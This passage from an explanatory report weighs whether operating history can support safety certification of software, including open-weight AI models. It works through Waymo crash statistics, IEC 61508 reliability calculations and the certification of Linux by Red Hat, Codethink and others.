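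A rough calculation suggests that one version of Waymo's system could show a clear improvement over human drivers in injury crashes after a month in use. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million miles through March, so Waymo was adding about 17 million a month by June. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over 17 million miles, compared with about 11 at Waymo's usual rate. Human drivers would have only about 4 serious crashes over the same distance, so even a month with none would be weak evidence of improvement.

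In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and its filing with NHTSA did not yet include a final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The cars are staying off freeways for now. If Waymo fixes the fault by changing the software, the new version will have no miles of its own. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the excellent figures in the table are not evidence about freeway driving.

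Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, while the safety standards set absolute limits on failures. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, the full 271.3 million miles would take about 14 million hours. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. But it would still be less than half of the 30 million hours that Annex D of IEC 61508 specifies for that level.

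Waymo's record still has some value despite these objections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The figure is now 82%, over nearly forty times as many miles. The two studies used somewhat different benchmarks, but the similar results suggest that Waymo's way of building and testing software keeps producing safe versions. That is evidence about the company's process, much like the "continuous improvement" that Albertella thought historical data might show for Linux.

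Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to judge whether its system is ready. An assessor reviewing such a case should not ignore 271 million miles of driving, because the record could expose a wrong assumption in the case or give the assessor more confidence in a sound one.

### Why open weights might have an advantage

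An open-weight model may suit a proven-in-use claim better than a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, for four reasons. Engineers have published parts of this case, but they were writing about Linux or machine-learning components in general. This section infers that their arguments also apply to open weights.

The first advantage of open weights is that a builder can keep the model file unchanged. For field history to count, Morikawa and Matsubara require identical software, and Ahmann requires the same item. A checksum can show that the builder's copy matches the weights used in the field. With a hosted model, the builder has to trust the provider to keep the same version running under the same name. The checksum covers only the weights, though, and changes to the surrounding software or hardware can still alter the output.

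A builder can also keep using an open-weight model after its developer stops supporting it. Mc Guire (2012), in *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP successfully kicked off*, gives long-term availability as one reason to use open-source software in safety systems. Factory machines can run for decades, and a provider may retire a hosted model long before then, which would end its field history. The UK AI Security Institute warns that developers can't roll back an open-weight release, which also means they can't withdraw a model that a builder relies on. But part of Mc Guire's argument was that open source also gives users the design, workflow and tools. Most open-weight releases provide much less, so a builder could keep running an old model without being able to repair it.

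Anyone can also retest the weights. Mc Guire thought open-source software was in some respects better suited to verification than other off-the-shelf products. If a machine with an open-weight model fails, an independent laboratory can load the same weights, replay the logged input and look for the cause. It can then try thousands of similar inputs to see how common the fault is. Outsiders can test a hosted model only while the provider offers that version, and usually without access to the weights.

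Finally, different companies can pool their hours, as Hetze wanted to do with Linux servers. Suppose twenty manufacturers each had 500 machines using the same model for the same narrow task, and each machine ran for 4,000 hours a year. Together they would collect 40 million hours a year, more than most of them could reach alone.

A hosted provider has one clear advantage, because it can log every request in one place. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn who is running it or how often it fails. The twenty manufacturers would have to record their own hours and failures, including embarrassing ones, and share them with one another. They would also have to agree on the same chip, supporting software and message format, and on what counts as a dangerous failure. Someone would have to write those requirements before the first machine shipped, which is what Hetze wanted ELISA to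 do for GM.

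## The case against: what the statistics require

If twenty manufacturers pooled 40 million hours in a year without a dangerous failure, a short calculation would show how low a failure rate those hours support. Both sides accept the calculation, but critics of field history object that it holds only under conditions that complex software rarely meets. They add that the strictest safety levels need more hours than anyone is likely to collect.

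### The basic calculation

Suppose an emergency shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands on average, and that one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through 100 demands without a failure is about 90%, falling to about 37% for 1,000 demands and 5% for 3,000. An engineer who has seen a system handle 3,000 demands without a failure can therefore be fairly sure that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this level of certainty 95% confidence.

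If p is the probability of failure on each demand, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, the engineer needs enough demands to bring that chance down to 1 − C. When p is small, the answer is very nearly:

n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / p

The logarithm is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, so the engineer needs 3/p or 4.6/p clean demands. For software that runs continuously, the same formula gives the number of clean hours, with p as the failure rate per hour. The 40 million pooled hours would support an upper limit of one dangerous failure per 13 million hours at 95% confidence.

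*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates the figures for the failure limits in IEC 61508. Littlewood is a software reliability specialist at City University London.

| Level | Failure limit per demand | Clean demands for 95% (99%) confidence | Failure limit per hour | Clean hours for 95% (99%) confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 (46) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (460,000) |
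| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 (460) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (4.6 million) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (4,600) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (46 million) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (46,000) | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (460 million) |

The hours are a tenth of those in Annex D of IEC 61508 because Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for the lenient end of each SIL's range, while Annex D uses the strict end. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, calls the two-sided ranges "silly" and uses only the upper limits. This is reasonable, since a function whose failure rate stays below the upper limit has met the requirement. But an assessor who follows Annex D will still ask for the larger number of hours.

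A thousand machines running the same model continuously would accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. If none failed dangerously, about four months of operation would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate is no more than one per million hours. Showing a limit of one per ten million hours would take 3.4 years, and one per 100 million would take 34 years. Every machine would have to keep the same version of the model throughout.

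A clean record also takes some luck. If the model's true rate is one failure per ten million hours, ten times better than a limit of one per million, there is still a 26% chance of at least one failure in the 3 million hours. If the model is only twice as good as the limit, the chance is 78%. So a manufacturer who plans to rely on field history needs software much better than the limit it has to meet.

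Mathematically, the attempt can continue after a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula that allows for failures. For an engineer with no prior opinion about the software, one failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p at 95% confidence, and from 4.6/p to 6.6/p at 99%. At 95% confidence, the thousand machines would then need six and a half months instead of four for the limit of one failure per million hours, and 5.4 years instead of 3.4 for one per ten million.

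However, the manufacturer can keep adding to its record only if it leaves the known fault in place, because a fix would restart the count. Few manufacturers would want to defend that choice to an injured worker.

The numbers are far more manageable for functions that act on demand. Real emergencies are rare, but engineers can simulate them. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe how engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. If the software fails such a test, engineers correct it and start the tests again.

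A model that answers in one second could work through 30,000 simulated demands, the number required for SIL 4, in less than nine hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and correctly recognises failures. For a model that works on demand, tests in a good simulator would probably provide stronger evidence than any number of downloads.

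### The conditions behind the formula

Assessors had told Ladkin and Littlewood about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and derive a SIL. The two researchers responded with a list of conditions for using the formula. It treats demands as independent, each with the same probability of failure, and engineers have to show that their software behaves this way.

One condition is that the software must be deterministic and "effectively stateless", meaning its output depends only on the current input. Some memory is acceptable if the software regularly returns to a known starting state. For example, a controller might store several temperature readings to calculate how fast a tank is heating up, and engineers can treat the whole series as one input.

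An operating system is much harder to fit into this scheme. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to use one in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, over three times the number in the table. The system builds up internal state from startup to shutdown, so everything it receives in between, including the timing, counts as one enormous input. No two runs are likely to have the same input. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the new use would have to repeat the logged inputs exactly, and they cannot see how anyone could show that it would.

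This seems too strict, because past runs can be evidence about future runs that differ in detail, provided that both come from the same population. A pollster, for example, needs only a random sample of the people who will vote. But a client who moves an operating system into a new product seldom has good grounds for believing that the system's past and future runs come from the same population.

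Another problem with Linux, by their account, is that its kernel does not begin each run in a defined state. At start-up, it leaves part of the working memory unchanged so that its random-number generator can use the contents as a seed.

The chance of failure must also stay constant over time. The operating log must include every failure, even one hidden by another failure, and no false alarms.

The mix of inputs in the new use has to be identical to the mix in the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood use the example of a maintenance mode to show why a similar mix is not enough. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a mode for inspecting the program's internal data, and the software stops doing its normal job. The developers know the combination, but a customer may not, and the operating logs probably leave it out. If the combination occasionally occurs in the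 customer's product, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the logs.

Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory. Ladkin (2024) argues in *State of the art for "safe Linux"* that people would very probably never have found the flaw if they had gone on using the library exactly as before. He calls it a "rotten and naive argument" to cite billions of hours of Windows use as proof of a SIL, and says he has never seen a believable operating history for a general-purpose operating system in a high-SIL function.

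Finally, engineers must rule out hidden influences. A developer once assured assessors that its programmers had deliberately kept the software from depending on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Logs from places with good reception would not have revealed the problem.

How well a language model meets these conditions depends on how a builder uses it. The table compares an agent, which works through long tasks and remembers what it has done, with a model that starts each request with an empty conversation.

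| Condition | Model that starts afresh | Agent with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Output depends only on the input | Achievable if the builder also fixes the random numbers, software and hardware | Only if everything since the last memory wipe counts as one input |
| Constant chance of failure | Plausible while the weights and the use stay the same | Doubtful, because the memory grows and later steps build on earlier ones |
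| Complete record of failures | Feasible if the model chooses from a few answers that a sensor can check | Hard, because a mistake may surface many steps later |
| Identical mix of inputs | Feasible for messages in a fixed format from one kind of machine | Hard, because the agent's own actions affect what it sees next |
| No hidden influences | Requires tests of the complete device | Requires the same for every tool and data source |

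A frozen model that starts afresh each time is closer to stateless than Linux is. Its weak point is the mix of inputs. A rare phrase could trigger a completely different kind of answer, much like a hidden maintenance mode, and nobody could find that phrase by reading the weights. A fixed message format would keep most such phrases out.

An agent's record is more like the operating system's. If 1,000 agents had their memories wiped every week, and each week counted as one run, they would complete 52,000 runs a year. A year without failures would support an upper limit of about one failure per 17,000 runs, but only if the runs were independent and typical of future runs. Runs would not be independent if the agents shared a memory or reacted to the same events. An agent whose memory is never wiped has only one run, which is unfinished.

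### Very low failure rates

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target than any in the table. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy that met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

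Butler and Finelli then looked at whether engineers could reach the target reliability faster. One common approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after one fix to less than 0.1% after six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach their target. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

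The bugs left after a long period of fixing tend to be those that rarely cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer. A developer who keeps retraining a model after each failure should expect diminishing returns too, and may introduce new faults.

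Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test cases, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Engineers would therefore have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which at rates this low takes as long as testing a single very reliable program. Having three open-weight models vote on each decision would raise the same doubt, especially if they shared much of their training text.

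Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would produce one failure on average at their target rate. They excluded such systems because they were writing about real-time control. But a factory might well use a model this way, for example to decide once a month whether a valve needs replacing.

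Part of their argument is out of date. They assumed that a test would rarely involve more than ten copies because fault-tolerant computers were so expensive. Copying model weights costs almost nothing, and a million devices running nonstop would reach 10 billion hours in about 14 months. A model's popularity therefore helps it accumulate hours, but doesn't help it meet the conditions on how the devices use it.

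Butler and Finelli's argument also does not rule out the lower safety levels. They use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3 and SIL 4 for continuous functions. SIL 1 and SIL 2 fall in the range they call moderate. IEC's 2016 specification set the same limit for proven-in-use software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

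Littlewood and Strigini show that if software has run for t hours without failure, and an engineer had no prior opinion about its reliability, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. More generally, the chance of surviving s more hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about 1 in 1,000.

An engineer who already thinks highly of the software can claim more, but most of the claim then comes from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the software has an even chance of lasting another million. In one version of their calculation, this person must have put the chance of lasting a million hours at 46% before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

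They apply similar reasoning to a developer's track record, which is relevant to a company like Waymo that keeps releasing new versions. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good versions in a row would give 92%, which is encouraging, but no assessor would accept a 1-in-12 chance that the next version misses its safety target.

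In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but objected to how people had used it. Many had cited it as showing that nobody could prove reliability beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The two had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they thought it would be "absurd" to apply the same one everywhere. Their work is therefore a very good reason to ask for the numbers behind a claim about an open-weight model, but a poor reason to reject every such claim.

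### Adding what engineers already know

The basic formula uses only the operating record. Engineers usually know more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine their prior beliefs with the record. But they have to specify those beliefs in detail, and a slightly optimistic choice can change the answer a lot.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way around this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, such as 90% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

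Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply the method to software that may have no dangerous faults. Suppose an assessor examines how the developers built and checked the software and is 90% confident that it has none. If the software then handles 1,000 demands without failing, the paper's formula gives at least a 97% chance that it will handle 1,000 more. With no prior opinion, the chance would be 50%. With the assessor's 90% confidence, the chance of handling the next 9,000 demands is still at least 93%.

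The improvement comes mostly from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the model has no faults. An assessor who starts at 50% can claim at least an 83% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 demands, and one who starts at 10% can claim only 48%. Nobody could be 90% confident that a general-purpose language model has no faults. That figure might be defensible for a model that picks one of three answers to a message in a fixed format, but the assessor would need good evidence from analysis and testing, which the builder would usually have to produce.

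Rushby and colleagues also suggest that airliner certification already works in stages. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more over its lifetime. Certifiers cannot have evidence for all those flights in advance. They need enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. Flights during those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet.

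A machine builder could do the same by installing a model in 20 machines, then 200, then 2,000. This reduces the evidence needed at the start more than any other reply to the statistical objection. But somebody has to accept the risk from the early machines, and a SIL 2 function has to meet SIL 2 from its first day.

Bayesian methods can also make an assessor more cautious. Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that test results are independent. In one of their examples, an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster, and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the software meets its target first rises, then falls towards zero.

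A very long clean record might mean that the software is excellent, that the tests were all easy, or that nobody noticed the failures. In the most extreme case of clustering, software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would still have about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A thousand machines that send a model nearly the same message all day could produce a record like this, and their hours would count for much less than the total suggests.

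### Allowing for a different use

Peter Bishop, an author of the British studies of SOUP, worked with Povyakalo on a method for cases where the new mix of inputs differs from the old one. They sort demands into classes and divide each class's share of the new use by the number of failure-free tests in that class. Multiplying the largest result by 3.0 gives an upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence.

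In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure, spread across five classes, support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 if the new use has the same mix of classes. The rarest class had only six tests, or 0.2% of them. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in the new use, the limit rises to about 51 in 1,000, or 40 in 1,000 by a more exact calculation.

Targeted extra tests can prevent most of the increase in the limit. With 300 more tests for the rarest class, a rise of ten percentage points in any one class would multiply the limit by at most 2.3. With 300 more for every class, the same rise would not increase the limit.

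This is probably the most practical of the replies for a machine builder, who could sort the model's messages into classes, such as normal readings, a missing sensor and two sensors that disagree, and run extra tests on the rare ones. The method still assumes that the inputs within each class are much the same as before. It also doesn't help with a class that has never been tested, because the record cannot rule out that the model fails on every demand of that kind.

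An earlier method, from *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), uses counts of how often each piece of code runs to adjust the limit on a program's failure rate for a new mix of inputs. For a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, changing the mix multiplied the limit by between 0.9 and 346. The method suits ordinary programs, where different inputs take different paths through the code. Many language models use the same code and weights for every request, so the counts would be little help in judging whether a new kind of request is risky.

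Schäbe and Braband question the conditions themselves, complaining that approaches like Ladkin and Littlewood's lead to "very restrictive requirements". They rely instead on a theorem about rare events. If software has many faults that each cause failures rarely and independently, the failures as a whole will nearly follow the pattern that the basic formula assumes. This holds even if the software's output depends on every input it has ever received. Engineers can also treat random numbers inside the program like random events outside it. Both points would help with an agent, or with a model whose word choice is partly random.

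The theorem may still not fit a language model well, because a single weakness could cause errors on many kinds of request. Schäbe and Braband also keep the requirements for complete records and an unchanged version. They are less strict than Ladkin and Littlewood about the new environment, requiring only that it not differ significantly from the old one.

How much the new use may differ from the old depends on the reliability being claimed. In the worst case, the software fails every time it meets something unfamiliar. If 1 in 1,000 demands in the new use are unfamiliar, they could raise the failure probability by as much as 1 in 1,000. That might be tolerable for a function that may fail once in 100 demands, but it would use up the whole allowance of one that may fail once in 1,000. For a limit of one failure per million hours, unfamiliar situations would have to be rarer than one per million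 hours. No builder could promise that from logs alone, but a builder could design the machine to stop whenever a message falls outside the range that the logs cover.

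## The case for other evidence: how Linux was certified

In May 2025, the certification body Exida approved a version of Linux for safety-related work in cars. The evidence was mainly written requirements, tests and an argument that ordinary programs on the same computer cannot disturb the safety-critical ones. A 2002 study for the British government had relied much more on how many people used Linux.

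### The 2002 study for the British government

*Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems* (Pierce, 2002) reviewed the evidence for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Ministry of Defence and Civil Aviation Authority, which were considering a project to certify an operating system. It set three criteria: the designer of a safety application must know the operating system's behaviour precisely enough, that behaviour must suit the application, and the operating system must be reliable enough.

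Pierce thought operating systems were a special case. A program can check a graphics library's output and reject it, but it can't protect itself from an operating system failure without help from the hardware.

Pierce had a lot of field experience with Linux's reliability, most of it anecdotal. By a cautious estimate, 7 or 8 million Linux systems were in service. The 125,000 computers in a volunteer registry ran for 35 days on average before stopping, but the registry did not record why they stopped, so a planned upgrade counted the same as a crash. One internet provider had seen no failures on a Linux server in ten months, while a Windows NT server doing the same work failed every six weeks on average.

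Pierce's employer, the consultancy CSE International, had seen an average of more than 30,000 hours between Linux failures, and possibly close to 50,000. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours.

A reliability model from Adelard gave a better result. Its only inputs are the hours of use so far and the number of faults still in the software. Pierce assumed 100 faults and 20,000 computers running for a year, or about 175 million hours, and the model predicted well over a million hours between failures, which is in the SIL 2 range. Pierce called the calculation very approximate, and the number of faults was partly a guess. The prediction was at least twenty times better than what the consultancy had seen on its own machines, so it probably deserved more suspicion than it got.

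The other evidence was weaker. The Linux Test Project, a group that included major hardware makers, had about 550 tests, but nobody had linked them to a written specification or measured how much of the code the tests ran. Pierce read samples of the kernel and found them reasonably clear, although they did not follow the usual rules for writing safety-related software in C.

Pierce still concluded that standard Linux would be "broadly acceptable" for SIL 1 and SIL 2 if the hardware was good enough and Linux suited the application. SIL 3 might be feasible with more evidence, and SIL 4 was unlikely. Widespread use therefore provided much of the evidence for the two lower levels. Mc Guire took a stricter view of operating hours five years later.

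For SIL 3, Pierce proposed writing a single specification of how Linux should behave, tying every test to it, measuring how much code the tests exercised, and inspecting the riskiest parts by hand. The proposal did not call for more hours of use. Pierce estimated that the work would take six to eight person-years, or 18 months to two years for a team of four or five.

### SIL2LinuxMP and ELISA

OSADL tried something similar with SIL2LinuxMP, which it planned to run from late 2012 to mid-2014 with TÜV Rheinland as the independent validator. The project aimed to certify Linux to SIL 2 on an ordinary dual-core industrial computer, for machines such as robots and injection moulders. It did not cover applications, so each manufacturer would still have to certify its own.

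The kernel's developers had not followed IEC 61508, so OSADL relied on assessing their work after the fact. The project included a statistical study of how people develop the kernel, which is possible because the kernel's change history is public. A typical open-weight release has no comparable public history.

SIL2LinuxMP ended without a certificate. Bulwahn writes in *Certifying Linux* that in 2018, four years after the planned finish, the project's participants were still summarising research questions and suggesting possible solutions. He still considers the use of Linux in safety-related systems a challenge.

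The ELISA project, where Hetze later proposed a proven-in-use argument, held its first workshop in June 2019. According to Codethink, a British software company that takes part, some companies already using Linux in safety-critical products made another component responsible for safety. Others, it says, paid to harden and verify one version of Linux, often an old one, and rarely shared the resulting documents.

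ELISA wanted a method that avoided both, but it depends on volunteers and cannot promise a ready-made "safe Linux". More volunteers would not be enough, because a useful safety analysis has to be about a particular system, and ELISA does not build one.

### Writing the requirements afterwards

Engineers from Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Boeing have been trying to write some of the requirements that the kernel never had. *Introducing SW Requirements in the Linux kernel development process* (Paoloni, Stewart and Wolber, 2025) describes a trial on the kernel's tracing functions, which record what the kernel is doing. Each requirement must be testable and sits in the source code next to the function it describes. A script computes a short code, called a hash, from the requirement and the function. If either changes, the hash no longer matches and an engineer has to check that the two still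 agree.

The hardest part is deciding how much detail each requirement should include. A requirement is impossible to test if it leaves out important details of the design, but including every detail makes it as complicated as the program.

Kernel maintainers were sceptical. Paoloni and colleagues report that the maintainers wanted to know why the kernel needs specifications, who would write them and how many functions they would cover. The team rewrote its guidelines and prepared a third version of the proposal. In 2026, ELISA was planning a conference session on keeping requirements in separate files, so that design documents would not have to be in the code.

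Some people in the safety community doubt the value of such requirements. In a talk that ELISA summarised, Paul Albertella and Kaspar Matas of Codethink argued that detailed requirements tend to drift into "after-the-fact narratives". An engineer who works out what a function should do by reading its code may write a bug down as a requirement, and the test will then confirm that the bug is present. Pierce's answer was to report anything that looked like a defect to the kernel's maintainers and let them decide what they had intended.

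### Red Hat's certificate

Red Hat, which sells a widely used business version of Linux, announced in 2021 that it would produce a continuously certified version for vehicles. It started with a small part, the Linux maths library, and announced in June 2024 that Exida had certified it to ASIL B. The library was a sensible place to start because a function such as a square root has a correct answer that anyone can check.

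In January 2025, Exida issued a certificate for running safety-critical and ordinary programs on the same computer. The certificate was based on Red Hat's evidence of "freedom from interference", which means a fault in the navigation or music software cannot stop a safety program from working. FOSS Force reported that the certificate did not yet cover everything the operating system does.

The certificate for Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System followed in May. It is for ASIL B, the second-lowest level, which suits functions such as controlling brake lights. Exida assessed the software as a safety element out of context, which means it judged the software against assumed conditions of use. Customers receive a list of those assumptions, and a carmaker has to show that they hold in its own car. The first hardware in the certificate's scope was a Renesas chip, with a Qualcomm chip to follow.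 Red Hat now describes the system as production-grade.

Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel*, a blog post by the software researcher Derek Jones, explains that Red Hat treated the Linux manual pages, which tell programmers what each function does, as the specification. Red Hat extracted requirements from these pages and wrote tests for those requirements.

Jones had never seen anyone use manual pages this way in a formal setting, but he thought an experienced kernel engineer could probably derive meaningful requirements from them. They have a consistent structure, and people try to keep them up to date. They also avoid a weakness of using the source code as the specification, which is that code defines what a program does rather than what it is supposed to do.

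He also roughly estimated how many tests would be needed. If Linux has about 2,000 functions and 10,000 options, and each needs one test of correct use and one of incorrect use, that makes 24,000 test files. Testing combinations of options would multiply that by at least ten. A kernel for cars would probably leave out many features and need fewer tests.

One important piece seemed unfinished. Jones (2025) wrote in *It's raining Linux certifications*, a message to a safety mailing list, that Red Hat was still looking to connect the requirements from the manual pages with its tests.

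A reader of Jones's blog called the certificate "a joke". The reader was helping to develop a product certified to IEC 61508 and described how much effort an application of only 10,000 lines had taken. He or she asked how Red Hat had followed strict coding rules, tested all the code and documented every safety-related function in something as large as Linux. Jones replied that he saw the ASIL levels as steps towards more reliable software, and that competing companies would probably improve on the first certificate. That is a reasonable hope for the industry, but a carmaker can't tell from it whether the first certificate is good enough.

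Exida's Jonathan Moore was more confident in Red Hat's announcement, saying that an operating system with open-source components could "more than satisfy" the car standard. But Red Hat says it developed and validated the approach with Exida, which then issued the certificate. A careful buyer would want to read the full assessment report, especially the part on how Red Hat tested the requirements.

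### Codethink's assessment

Codethink took a different approach with CTRL OS, its own Linux-based operating system. Exida assessed it against IEC 61508 over three rounds of meetings between August 2023 and February 2025. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) concluded that Codethink's development process met the relevant requirements for SIL 3 and that Codethink could go on to complete the work and submit it for a final assessment.

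The scope was four features of CTRL OS:

- running critical programs on a real-time schedule
- detecting when a critical program uses more processing time than it should
- detecting when a critical program misses a deadline
- stopping a program

Codethink's method assumes that any piece of software could go wrong, rather than trying to show that the rest of Linux is free of faults. Engineers analyse how the system might misbehave, inject faults and repeat their tests automatically whenever the code changes. A separate safety monitor, written in another programming language, checks the part of Linux that schedules programs. If the monitor detects a problem, it triggers a watchdog, an independent safeguard against a computer that has stopped working properly.

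The diagrams in Codethink's safety documents show how components interact but not how they are designed internally. This is encouraging for anyone with a component that is hard to read. However, the kernel's source code was open to review, and Moore describes three rounds of review: by the original maintainers, by the maintainers of a software collection that Codethink builds on, and by Codethink itself.

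Exida found the test plans suitable but did not assess specific test results, which leaves a large gap in the assessment. Codethink (2025) nonetheless announced that Exida had validated its safety argument for using CTRL OS "up to SIL 3 / ASIL D". That was generous, because CTRL OS still needed a final assessment before it could be called suitable for those levels. No final certificate seems to have been issued by December 2026.

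In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (Ladkin, 2025), a message to the same mailing list, Ladkin made the more basic complaint that he could not tell what Exida was saying CTRL OS was suitable for. A SIL applies to a safety function, and CTRL OS is not attached to any machine that has a safety function.

Paul Sherwood of Codethink (Sherwood, 2025) replied in the same thread that, as he understood it, Exida regarded CTRL OS as "a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage", meaning it should detect a large share of the dangerous failures it is meant to detect. He added that the car industry does certify software by itself, as a safety element out of context.

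Jones joined the discussion and found the report, like several of Exida's reports on industrial instruments, "somewhat impenetrable" (Jones, 2025). Ladkin disagreed about the instrument reports. He had been reading such reports for fifteen years, and each stated exactly which requirements the device met.

A certificate is harder to interpret for an operating system, which can do almost anything, than for a flowmeter, which measures flow. The four features partly answer Ladkin, because a machine builder could rely on CTRL OS to detect a missed deadline and test whether it does. But until Exida assesses the finished product, the builder can learn more from "SIL 3" about how Codethink works than about how well CTRL OS detects missed deadlines.

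### Leaving the kernel out of the safety claim

The German company emlix gives its monitor an even larger role. The company's *Making it possible to build safe and secure systems with Linux* describes a system whose safety does not depend on the Linux kernel. Software outside the kernel checks whether the safety application is running correctly and raises an alarm if it can't confirm this. Processor features limit what Linux can access. TÜV Nord assessed the design favourably for SIL 2 and ASIL B.

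emlix dismisses attempts to make Linux itself dependable as "reverse engineering" in more polite language. It argues that Linux is too big, has too few specifications and changes too often for anyone to repeat the analysis with each release. emlix sells a competing product, and what TÜV Nord assessed was a minimum version, with a full one still in development. But the argument about repeated analysis is strong, and it is hard to see Red Hat avoiding that cost.

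But an alarm doesn't keep a machine running. Each project has to decide what the machine should do after one. If stopping is the only safe response, a machine whose kernel often malfunctions will be safe, but it will stop too often for anyone to want to use it.

### The usual routes for open-source software

Most open-source projects that seek certification now use evidence of this kind. *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026) lists four common options: Route 3S of IEC 61508, clause 12 of ISO 26262 for simpler car software, ISO/PAS 8926 for complex car software, and a safety element out of context, which Red Hat chose. ISO/PAS 8926 is due to become part of the next edition of ISO 26262.

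He puts proven in use in a separate group of options to "handle with care" and again calls it "very questionable". He accepts that Linux runs in advanced driver-assistance systems today, but those versions are so heavily customised that they provide little evidence about anyone else's. The same group also includes splitting a safety requirement between components so that the open-source part needs only ordinary quality management.

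The projects in the survey also differ in when they did the safety work:

| Project | What it is | Approach to certification |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Small real-time operating system | Planned for certification early, using Route 3S for selected parts of the code |
| L4Re | Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer | One company controls development, with an ASIL D version due in late 2026 |
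| ThreadX | Small real-time operating system | Certified before its owner released the code |

An AI developer could follow ThreadX's example and do much of the safety work before releasing the weights, while it still has the training data and the people who chose it. A machine builder who starts two years later has neither. But few developers of general-purpose models have a particular machine in mind, and they would need to at least assume one to know what to test.

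Ahmann warns that nobody controls how marketing departments use words like "safe" or "SIL qualified". He advises buyers to find out which component is really responsible for safety and to prove that the watchdog works.

### What a model would need

None of these projects certified an AI model, but Pierce's plan for certifying Linux to SIL 3 is specific enough to adapt. Suppose a machine builder wants an open-weight model to read sensor messages from the blade machine and output "run", "slow" or "stop".

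| Planned step for Linux | Possible counterpart for the model |
|---|---|
| One specification of how the kernel behaves | Rules for the model's one task, such as which messages must produce "stop" |
| Tests linked to the specification | Tests of every rule, including with missing and contradictory readings |
| Measurement of how much code the tests run | Measurement of how many kinds of message the tests include |
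| Inspection of the riskiest code | Review of the program that runs the model, and experiments on the weights |
| List of known defects | Shared list of messages that the model gets wrong |

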